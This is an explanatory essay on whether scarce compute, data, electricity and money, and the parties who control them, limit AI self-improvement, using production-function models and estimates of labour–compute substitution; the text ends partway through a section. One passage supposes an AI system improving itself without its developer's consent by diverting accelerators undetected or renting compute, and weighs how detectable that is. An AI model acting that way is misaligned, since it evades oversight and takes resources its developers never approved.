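# Compute, training data and money as limits on AI self-improvement, and who controls them

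## What AI self-improvement is and what it consumes

AI self-improvement means using AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce more capable AI systems. It is recursive when the improved systems do the next round of that work. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already delegate much of their research to their own models, and some researchers expect the process to speed up as the models get better. How much it can speed up depends partly on skill and partly on the supply of chips, electricity, data and money, most of which are owned by someone.

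*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the idea of AI self-improvement its best-known form. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, the machine "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

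Good's argument goes directly from skill at design to a series of better machines and leaves out materials. A design is only a set of instructions. Somebody still has to make the parts, power them, pay for both and, if the machine learns, find data for it to learn from. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) does estimate the price of a first machine, based on the ten billion neurons of the human cortex, and thinks it "cheap at the price". But he then has people ask that machine to design "a far more economical and larger machine" and, having assumed it will be economical, leaves out the cost of all later machines. In the same essay he worries that a machine might be too selfish to design its own replacement. He suggests letting it improve itself, for example "by becoming larger", which would require more hardware.

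In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) dispute that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or a shortage of some other input may hold the process back.

### Four notions under one name

People use "self-improvement" for very different things. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) lists models that revise their own answers, models that train on data they generated, agents that rewrite their own code, and systems that carry out AI research by themselves. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) defines it more narrowly, as a system that takes part in modifying itself, keeps the modifications, and uses the revised version for the next round. Compute, data and money matter little when an agent rewrites the code around it on hardware it already has,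 but they matter much more when a system trains its successor. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is. The most useful answer for studying these limits is in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), where the improving system may include human researchers, laboratories and their computing infrastructure, so what improves can be a whole laboratory, with the model as one part.

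People can easily confuse AI that helps with research, AI that does all of it, progress that keeps speeding up on its own, and an intelligence explosion.

AI that merely helps is the weakest of these. Cunningham and colleagues use "feedback loop" for any case where a system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow, which is true of most technologies and has long been true of AI. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, treat automation as a matter of degree, from a model that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that do all of the work. Help with one part of the work can speed up the whole surprisingly little. *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 forum post, estimates that a 1.6-times speed-up in engineering makes AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The gain shrinks at each step because engineering is only one part of research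 labour, research labour is only one input to better algorithms (compute for experiments is another), and better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside bigger training runs and more data.

Cunningham and colleagues define full automation as AI being able, on its own, to make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at equal cost. They call this "automatability", since a company might keep its human researchers anyway, for instance because of regulation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. The definition includes the condition "given enough compute".

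Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up while outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute, stay fixed. This happens, roughly, when a 1% gain in algorithms raises the rate of further gains by more than 1%. Full automation does not guarantee it, because progress in an automated laboratory could still slow down as each advance becomes harder than the last. Full automation is not required either, since a laboratory that still employs people could meet the condition if its models helped enough. Self-sustaining acceleration is usually called a software intelligence explosion when the stock of chips stays fixed and all the gains come from software.

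Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion strictly, as capabilities reaching infinity in finite time. If capability doubles in twelve months, then in six, then in three, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. If the doubling time instead shrinks from twelve months towards a floor of six, progress keeps accelerating but never explodes in this sense. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, point out in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that frictions in finite natural systems usually slow growth long before it becomes infinite, which produces an S-shaped curve, but nobody knows where those frictions begin for AI research.

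### Making a frontier model

Building a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, starts with pretraining. The developer trains a very large neural network on an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people, adjusting the network's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. This takes data and training compute, which developers measure in operations, single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Lawmakers have also started to use this measure. The EU's AI Act places requirements on the providers of models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*).

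The operations run on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. One accelerator running for one hour is a chip-hour. If an accelerator sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 10²⁵ operations take about 7 million chip-hours, or 10,000 accelerators running for 29 days. If each accelerator, with its share of the cooling, draws one kilowatt, the run uses about 7 gigawatt-hours of electricity. At two dollars a chip-hour, it costs about $14 million, excluding staff. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries make up around a third of the cost of training a model.

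Pretraining yields a model that predicts text. Developers train it further so that it can work through problems, and much of this training is now reinforcement learning. In the version that Salvaggio describes, the model attempts tasks whose answers a program can check, such as coding or mathematics problems, and the next stage of training favours the kind of text that led to correct answers. The data are the tasks and their graders, which people or other models have to write. This further training also uses training compute, and Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year the stages after general pretraining have started to match and overtake pretraining as the most compute-intensive part of training.

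Before any of this, the developer uses trial runs to help choose the shape of the network, the mix of data and the tasks. Someone has an idea, writes the code, trains one model with the change and one without (usually small ones), and compares them. These runs use experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and that the other 90% went on experiments, meaning training that did not directly shape a released product.

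Small trials can also mislead. In a note to his essay, Good passes on a warning he had heard from R. A. Fairthorne in 1962 that experiments on artificial neural nets may be misleading when the nets have too few components. If so, the trials have to grow along with the models. Genewein and colleagues likewise argue that artificial researchers, however fast they think, must run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results.

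Such researchers already exist in a limited form. Running a finished model takes inference compute, whether the model answers a customer or investigates a research question. Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success was measured by how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, for roughly $18,000 of compute, or a little over $22 an hour. Humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models, on which experiments are also most expensive. Still, companies can buy this kind of research labour by the chip-hour,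 and they are doing so. OpenAI said in July 2026, in a statement quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

Training, experiments and inference largely compete for the same accelerators. Chan and colleagues expect that many copies of an artificial researcher could run in parallel "as long as there is available compute". Genewein and colleagues think the number of copies could probably increase twentyfold within hours if the owner gives them priority over other workloads. In an AI laboratory, though, those other workloads include the experiments that the artificial researchers would run.

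Genewein and colleagues break recent AI progress into three yearly growth rates, which they multiply together. Each year, hardware delivers about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, investment in compute grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms get the same result with about a third of the operations. The product is a little over 11, which they round down to 10, a figure they call conservative. With a fixed stock of chips, only the algorithmic factor of 3 would remain, though one estimate they cite puts it at 6. That factor could also change. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued growth in compute, so a freeze could slow it, while a large number of artificial researchers could speed it up. Much of the disagreement about self-improvement is about which of these effects is larger.

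### The argument from scarce inputs

The claim that those who control the inputs could limit self-improvement rests on four premises.

1. More or cleverer AI research labour cannot replace the other inputs: compute, data, electricity and money.
2. Few parties hold those inputs.
3. Those parties are able to limit how others use them, or to limit their own use, and are willing to do so.
4. An AI system could not get the inputs another way.

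If all four premises are true, concentrated control over the inputs can limit how fast AI improves itself. Genewein and colleagues distinguish limits that hold progress on a plateau for years from frictions that only slow it, and the premise about replacement may hold only in the weaker sense. Anthropic writes that once AI systems build their own successors, the pace depends entirely on the availability of compute (or on how fast the systems find efficiencies). Whoever holds the chips sets the pace if efficiencies come slowly, but has much less bargaining power if they come quickly and finding them doesn't require many large experiments.

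Whether a few parties hold the inputs to AI self-improvement depends on which groups one counts. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the leading developers together probably still use less than half of the world's AI compute, so counting only those developers probably leaves out most of it. Chip suppliers, or the states that can restrict chip sales, may be a smaller group with more power.

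Whether a developer can slow down and whether it will are also separate questions. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, but the systems for verifying this do not exist yet. Good went further in 1962, proposing that there should sooner or later be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations. Control over compute, training data and money applies earlier, to what any such machine would need.

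### With and without the developer's consent

A developer can run self-improvement on purpose, or an AI system can pursue it without the developer's consent. The difference is permission, which has little to do with how much humans take part. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls self-improvement "autonomous" when AI systems do most of the work with limited human direction, and adds that this need not mean independence from human infrastructure or resources. A laboratory could let its agents run the entire research programme overnight and still have approved every chip-hour. Good saw that consent could fail, and wrote that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (from the longer passage transcribed in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*).

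When the developer is willing, premise 4 matters little, because the developer already has accelerators or can order more. The argument then depends mainly on whether the inputs set the pace (premise 1) and whether anyone would use them to slow self-improvement (premise 3). The developer is often a large holder of these inputs itself, so a limit requires either self-restraint or pressure from a supplier, an investor or a government. Premise 2 matters here because a supplier's refusal achieves little unless the other suppliers also refuse.

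If a system tried to improve itself without its developer's consent, the developer would almost certainly be willing to stop it, since no company wants its machines diverted to a purpose it never approved, but it would have to notice first. The argument then depends mostly on Premise 4, because the system would have to divert its developer's accelerators undetected or find money to rent others. Compute outside the leading laboratories therefore matters too. Premise 1 also matters, because it determines how much compute the system would need. On the rough figures above, a pretraining run of 10²⁵ operations draws ten megawatts for a month, which would show up on someone's electricity bill. If better algorithms could replace most of that compute, the system would need far fewer accelerators. Rewriting the agent code around an existing model uses too little electricity to be noticeable on a bill.

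## When an input becomes a bottleneck

An input is a bottleneck when its scarcity limits output however much the other inputs grow. A laboratory can depend on an input without being limited by it in this way. Experimental compute is a bottleneck if a laboratory's research output would level off, rather than rise without limit, when it added as many artificial researchers as it liked but kept only the accelerators it now has for experiments.

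An input can be expensive without being a bottleneck. The $18,000 of compute that Anthropic's agents used on one safety problem was a cost but not a bottleneck, because a developer facing a higher bill can pay it or use more of another input.

A delay postpones progress without limiting how far it goes. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) count slow processes, mainly training runs, among the frictions on self-improvement. A training run can take three months or more. If every round of self-improvement took three months and could not be shortened, but squared the laboratory's score on some measure of capability, a score of 2 would become 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 within a year.

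Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of one round of self-improvement the "generation time". With a fixed generation time, progress can grow faster than any exponential, but it cannot become infinite by any given date, because only finitely many rounds happen before then. An intelligence explosion in the strict sense requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough, and Ord thinks it highly unlikely that rounds could become arbitrarily short. If each round multiplied capability by the same factor, and progress accelerated only because rounds got shorter, growth would become exponential once rounds reached their minimum length.

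A ceiling is a level that output cannot pass. Some ceilings do not depend on supply. For example, if the low-level code that runs on an accelerator already uses half of the chip's capacity, rewriting that code can at most double its efficiency, whatever else the laboratory buys. A bottleneck also creates a ceiling, but supplying more of the scarce input raises it, so bottlenecks interest anyone who wants to set the pace of AI from outside.

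### Amdahl's law

Bottlenecks often appear because another part of the process got faster. The typical engineer at Anthropic added eight times as much code per day to the company's codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because its AI model, Claude, now writes much of it. The company warns that counting lines of code overstates the gain in productivity. People still had to review the code, and that review became the bottleneck.

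Anthropic describes this as a case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. Suppose an engineer spends 80% of the week writing code and 20% reviewing it. If writing becomes ten times faster, the whole job becomes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if writing takes no time at all, the job becomes only five times as fast, because reviewing still takes as long as before.

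Anthropic has since had an automated Claude reviewer check every proposed change. In a retrospective test, the company found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. So AI can take over part of the slow step too, and the bottleneck then moves to whatever people still do. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Jones (2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones concludes that growth accelerates only once automation has removed the vast majority of such weak links.

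An AI system can learn to review code, but it is much less clear that it can learn to do without experiments. Economists have a standard formula for working out what would follow if it can and if it can't.

### A formula for research output

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies this formula, the constant-elasticity production function, to AI research. With L for research labour and E for experimental compute, research output Y is

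Y = [aL^ρ + (1 − a)E^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, and a is the weight on labour, between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, meaning that progress needs both. When it is above 1, they are substitutes.

Suppose a is 0.5, today's labour, compute and output each count as 1, and research labour then grows 100-fold while experimental compute stays the same. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, so the labour term is 0.5/100 = 0.005 and the compute term stays at 0.5. Their sum is 0.505, and raising it to the power −1 gives 1.98, so a hundred times the research labour produces about twice the progress. If σ is 2, ρ is 0.5, the sum is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 = 5.5, and its square is about 30. At σ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, but as σ approaches 1 the result approaches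 the square root of L × E, which is 10.

| σ | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 30 | no ceiling |

The ceiling appears whenever σ is below 1, because ρ is then negative. A large number raised to a negative power is small, so adding labour shrinks the labour term towards zero while the compute term stays the same. Output approaches (1 − a)^(1/ρ) × E and never passes it. Extra researchers can relieve only the part of the shortage that comes from having too few researchers, not too few experiments. At σ = 0.5, going from 100 times the labour to 200 times adds only 0.5 per cent to output, whereas doubling experimental compute nearly doubles it. Above σ = 1, ρ is positive, so the labour term and output both grow without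 limit as labour increases.

Labour may also have to grow a great deal before output gets near the ceiling. Raising σ from 0.83 to 0.91 lifts the ceiling from 32 to 1,024, yet a hundredfold increase in labour gives similar results at both values. Forethought therefore thinks a compute bottleneck could barely affect the early stages of a software intelligence explosion and still stop the later ones.

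At σ = 0.5, the formula becomes Amdahl's law if a is the share of time spent on the step being sped up, L is that step's speed-up, and E is 1.

There are good reasons not to rely heavily on the formula. Economists use it largely because it has convenient mathematical properties. According to Forethought, they often estimate σ where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while a software intelligence explosion would multiply research labour by many powers of ten. Such estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of workers becoming cleverer or thinking faster. For AI research, published estimates of σ range from no substitution to easy substitution, as Tadepalli notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats elastic substitution between compute and labour as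 one of two necessary conditions for an explosion.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues doubt that anyone knows the right formula for AI research, since nobody understands well how much the research gains from extra intelligence. So their condition needs only elasticities, meaning the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%.

Algorithmic progress can sustain its own acceleration only if each 1% gain in efficiency raises the amount gained per month by more than 1%. If algorithmic efficiency is at 100 and improves by 10 a month, it grows by 10%. At 101, an improvement of 10.1 a month is still 10% growth, so growth speeds up only if the monthly improvement is larger than 10.1.

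Past improvements affect new ones in two ways. They do so directly, because earlier ideas can make the next ones easier or harder to find. Call this effect d. They also work through AI: a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the capabilities of AI systems by c per cent, and each 1% gain in capabilities raises the rate of new improvements by r per cent. The effects along the loop multiply, so the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

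d + c × r > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues report that d is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has needed ever more researchers. Studies of software, including AI, have also found the direct effect too weak by itself. The loop through AI has to make up the difference. Their rough calculation for 2026 suggests that the loop is not yet strong enough, though it appears to be getting stronger.

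Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on the total. If d = 0.4, c = 0.5 and r = 1, which are again invented figures, the total is 0.9. If algorithmic efficiency takes twelve months to double the first time, the tenth doubling takes about 22 months, so progress continues but keeps slowing. With a total of exactly 1, which would be something of a coincidence, every doubling takes twelve months and growth is exponential. If r rises to 1.4, the total becomes 1.1 and the tenth doubling takes a little over six months. In theory, then, a small change in one elasticity can determine whether progress slows or accelerates.

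Experimental compute and inference compute affect how large r is, because a more capable AI system finds better algorithms only if it has chips to run on and can test its ideas. Training compute and data affect c, because a better training algorithm yields a more capable model only when somebody uses it to train one. A shortage of any of these inputs can weaken the loop, and so can a shortage of human labour if AI systems help with some parts of research but lack the judgement for others.

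Cunningham and colleagues also consider an acceleration that stays narrow. AI systems might keep getting better at optimising algorithms, where a program can check the result, while a lack of suitable data holds back their broader abilities. The self-improvement loop would then keep accelerating in the laboratory without a matching acceleration in the economy.

### Why an acceleration may be only a spurt

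The condition applies only at a given moment, because the elasticities in it can change. In the production function with σ = 0.5, when labour and compute are both at today's level, 1% more labour raises research output by 0.5%. If labour grows a hundredfold while compute stays the same, 1% more labour raises output by only 0.01%. If more capable AI acts like extra labour, r then falls to about a fiftieth of its old value. In the example with a total of 1.1, the total would fall to about 0.41, and the acceleration would end because it had increased research labour so much more than compute.

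Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt" and describe two more ways one can happen. First, AI may improve only some of the algorithms that a laboratory uses. Suppose two processes each take half of a laboratory's compute, and AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient. The compute needed for the same work falls by slightly less than half, so overall efficiency rises to 1.98 times its earlier level, and nearly all of the remaining compute use comes from the process that AI has not improved. Second, there may be little room to improve an algorithm, as with the chip code that can become at most twice as efficient. Growth spurts would be more likely if, as Cunningham and colleagues expect, AI helps most where checking a result takes few resources, for instance in making finished models run faster, and less in designing new network architectures, where checking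 takes many.

Tadepalli adds that automating research can cause a shortage of inference compute. In this model, tasks are complements and AI can do a growing share of them. The tasks that only people can do limit research output, and automating more tasks raises that limit. At σ = 0.5, halving the human-only share makes the limit four times as high, partly because the same people can concentrate on fewer tasks. But if the laboratory has only enough inference compute for the equivalent of 10,000 researchers and automates twice as many tasks with the same chips, those 10,000 must cover twice as many tasks. To keep accelerating, the laboratory must both automate tasks and increase the research it gets from each chip fast enough, and rapid progress on one cannot make up for slow progress on the other. The model leaves out shortages of experimental and training compute, which could stop an acceleration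 even if the laboratory meets both requirements.

The elasticities can rise, too. Cunningham and colleagues think the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because the early models were of little use to researchers. In a note for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, two of the same authors write that they do not find the evidence for any proposed bottleneck overwhelming and cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. A spurt is easy to imagine from the mathematics, but nobody can work out from it how long the spurt would last.

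### Scarcity and control

A scarce input limits progress whatever its owners intend, but it gives someone control only if they can hold it, measure how much others have, and refuse to supply more. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues for regulating AI through compute on much the same grounds, because compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is extremely concentrated.

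Electricity meets these requirements only in part. Meters measure it precisely, and a utility can turn down a new data centre. But many companies generate electricity, all other industries need it, and a refusal usually applies to one site. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite, but a developer that loses one site can try another. A power shortage could slow every laboratory at once without letting anyone decide how fast a particular laboratory improves its AI.

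Published research ideas fail the test almost completely. New ideas are scarce and get scarcer as researchers use up the easy ones, so their scarcity may well limit progress. But once a paper is out, nobody can withdraw the idea, and one laboratory's use of it doesn't leave less for others. Google researchers published the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and their competitors have built on it ever since. A company can keep its next idea secret, but it cannot stop a rival from having the same idea, and there is no unit for counting a rival's ideas.

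Advanced chips are relatively easy to control because someone has to manufacture and ship them, sellers can count them, and engineers know how many operations each can perform. In October 2022 the United States banned sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI and restricted the equipment for making them. The rule exempted gaming chips, but *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that consumer chips are becoming powerful enough for some of the uses the controls were meant to prevent.

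It is harder to measure what chips are used for than to count them. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required American developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, but such a rule depends on honest reports or some way of checking them. Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos and that their inputs are general-purpose. A government could know how many accelerators a company bought and still not know whether the company was using them to serve customers or to train a successor model.

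A party that can hold, measure and refuse an input may still gain little by refusing it. If research labour and compute are substitutes, withholding compute makes progress slower and more expensive but doesn't cap it. If they are complements, withholding compute does cap progress, at a level that depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between them. With equal weights in the production function, a supplier that froze a laboratory's experimental compute would cap its progress at twice the present pace if σ were 0.5, but at about a thousand times the present pace if σ were 0.91.

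## Whether more AI researchers can make up for scarce experimental compute

A laboratory that cannot get more chips for experiments can still add AI researchers. Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion think this would soon stop helping. They argue that reasoning alone cannot show whether a new training method will work, so a million AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would have to queue to test their ideas. They also expect the queue to get longer, because ideas get harder to find and each advance needs more tests than the last.

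A million may be an underestimate. Chan and colleagues divide the roughly 10¹³ tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) that OpenAI's chips can generate in a day by the about 500,000 tokens that models produced on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. The result is the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that models match expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, a common Nvidia accelerator, and about half of its compute that year went to research and development. Divided among 20 million researchers, that half would provide about one H100 equivalent for every 23 researchers.

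According to Epoch AI, a million H100s could handle dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. If a million researchers each wanted one such run, and fifty ran at a time for three months each, the last would finish after 5,000 years. No laboratory would work this way, and the dispute is about how far researchers could shrink their experiments, improve them and run fewer. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that a laboratory also needs ways to coordinate so many researchers before it can use them all at once.

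### Where research compute goes

Epoch AI based its estimate that only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute went to final training runs in 2024 on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown investors. The documents put the year's spending at $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute. Epoch AI raised the research figure to $2 billion because OpenAI's accounts spread that bill over several years. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates research from training, so Epoch AI combined the two into a total of $5 billion. It then estimated that the final runs behind about a year's releases, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, had cost roughly $500 million. The documents dated from September 2024, so their figures for the last months of that year were projections.

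Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, against 9.6% at OpenAI. OpenAI spent more than twenty times as much on research compute as either company, so low shares for final runs do not seem limited to the largest companies. The rest of the spending pays for experiments, but also for generating synthetic data and training models that the companies never release. Because chips often sit idle between experiments, the experiments' share of spending overstates their share of computing operations.

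Denain and Wu also ask whether companies behind the frontier can skip experiments by copying what the leaders have learned. If so, these companies should spend relatively more on final training runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai doesn't, so the question remains open.

A laboratory might spend this heavily on experiments because nothing can substitute for them, or because chips have become so cheap that it uses them in place of people's time.

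### What wages and chip prices imply

The two explanations predict different responses to a change in prices. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, uses this to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. If a laboratory chooses the cheapest mix of staff and chips for the research it wants to do, the production function implies

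ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/p),

where K is research compute, H the number of staff, w the wage and p the price of compute. Suppose chips become half as expensive relative to staff. If σ is 0.5, the laboratory uses only 1.4 times as much compute per employee, and compute takes a smaller share of the budget. If σ is 1, it uses twice as much and the shares stay the same. If σ is 2, it uses four times as much, because it is replacing work that people would have done.

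Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one laboratory in one year. They took headcounts from a business database and chip prices from cloud rental rates. Wages came from financial statements where these existed and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and similar sources. They had almost no data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio *The Information* reported for OpenAI's spending in 2024.

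The baseline estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips, is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. That would make the two strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not necessarily hold back a software intelligence explosion.

As released models get bigger, useful experiments may have to get bigger too, so the relevant input may be the number of experiments researchers can run near the scale of the largest models. Whitfill and Wu then use a second version of their model, which measures this number as research compute divided by training compute. In this version, they estimate σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments rises with them.

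The two versions give opposite answers because one uses the price of an operation and the other uses the price of a frontier-scale experiment. Over the decade, the price of an operation fell steeply compared with wages, and laboratories spent a growing share of their money on compute. Buyers who spend a larger share on something as it gets cheaper are substituting it for something else. But frontier models grew faster than chips got cheaper. If an operation costs a tenth as much and a frontier model takes a hundred times as many operations, one frontier-scale experiment costs ten times as much. By that measure, laboratories spent a larger share on something that was getting more expensive, as people do when they can't replace it.

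Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw compute were the right input, controlling for training compute should not have changed the estimate. It changed the estimate enormously, which is some reason to prefer the frontier version. But this version also depends more on the weakest data. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of frontier-scale experiments never changes, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the result badly wrong. Under the same assumption, once the regression controls for training compute, only headcount is left to explain, so a σ near zero means that laboratories did not employ fewer people when staff became more expensive relative to chips. Fast-growing companies might do that for many reasons unrelated to how research works.

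The baseline estimate isn't robust either. It falls to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu use only the years from 2020 on, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, though only by about one standard error. In the frontier version, the estimate is close to zero or negative in every check. Overall, the study provides better evidence about what the answer depends on than about the answer itself.

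### Getting more from the same chips

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's 2025 note on compute bottlenecks, thinks AI researchers could get round most of the shortage, most simply by running smaller experiments and extrapolating. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Daniel Eth, gives the example of GPT-4. OpenAI accurately predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

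However, it is easier to predict how a known design will behave at a larger scale than to find out whether a new design is any good. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest algorithmic advances of the past needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Davidson disputes this kind of argument. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. If a shortage of these experiments were a bottleneck, he argues, algorithmic progress would have slowed. This is a good point, but it assumes that progress did not slow, and nobody has measured progress precisely enough to be sure. It also concerns the whole world's compute, and a single laboratory may have kept its ratio of experiments to training runs roughly steady.

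AI researchers could also choose and run their experiments better. They could catch bugs before a run starts, drop unpromising ideas, stop a run as soon as its result is clear and study each result more closely. Human researchers skimp on all of this because they have little time. The sceptic in Davidson's account accepts these savings but replies that they run out. If half of a laboratory's runs are wasted on bugs and bad ideas, perfect planning doubles the number of useful runs, but only once. After that, progress slows again as ideas get harder to find.

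More efficient algorithms don't have this limit, or at least don't reach it so soon. When AI software becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability with the same chips. Davidson thinks this "completely pulls the rug out" from under the objection, which assumed that one of the inputs was fixed. But in Whitfill and Wu's frontier version, better algorithms also make the best model that the laboratory can train more capable, so an experiment near the new frontier uses as large a fraction of the chips as before. A laboratory could avoid this by not advancing its frontier for a while and using the whole efficiency gain to run more experiments, but it would then be looking for improvements at a scale it had already searched. Eth and Davidson concede that some past progress may have come from finding the easy ideas at each new scale of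 hardware, and with a fixed stock of chips there would be no new scales.

A laboratory might also turn to research that needs few large experiments, such as better prompts, short rounds of further training, or the software that connects a model to tools. Davidson argues that the usual formula assumes the scarcest input limits progress, when there may be several separate routes to better AI and only one has to stay open. On this view, the objection succeeds only if scarce compute blocks every route. Nobody knows how much progress is possible through the routes that need little compute, and Eth and Davidson expect that relying on them would be slower than having more chips.

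### How fast research could possibly go

Davidson's other main argument is that a low σ would imply an implausibly low limit on the pace of AI software progress. Researchers at Epoch AI had cited an estimate of 0.7 for σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing. With equal weights, that would limit AI software progress to about six times today's pace, even with an unlimited number of AI researchers of unlimited intelligence. The economic estimates Davidson had heard of imply limits between about 2 and 100 times today's pace. He finds a limit below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, given everything such researchers could do to improve experiments and optimise code. He concludes that σ is most likely between about 0.83 and 1.

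Davidson has little to go on except his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, and he admits that a sceptic could simply accept a low limit. Some people in the field might do so. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, interviewed researchers expected that the time needed to run experiments would constrain progress even if cognitive labour were abundant, and thought that the overall pace might be between 2 and 20 times faster. They were very unsure, and they were considering abundant labour rather than unlimited labour, but their whole range is below 30, and Davidson finds it hard to believe that the limit is even that low.

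His argument about researchers' quality is stronger than his argument about their number. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a laboratory became as good as its best employee. If they are right, raising everyone to that level would already reach the limit estimated from manufacturing, and under that limit AI systems smarter than any human could not speed up progress any further. Eight guesses are weak evidence about the effect of researchers' quality, but the manufacturing estimates provide no evidence about it.

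### No ceiling and still no explosion

If σ is 1, output has no ceiling, and Davidson considers the returns to research in that case "comfortably good enough" for a software intelligence explosion. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) reach the opposite result with the same σ.

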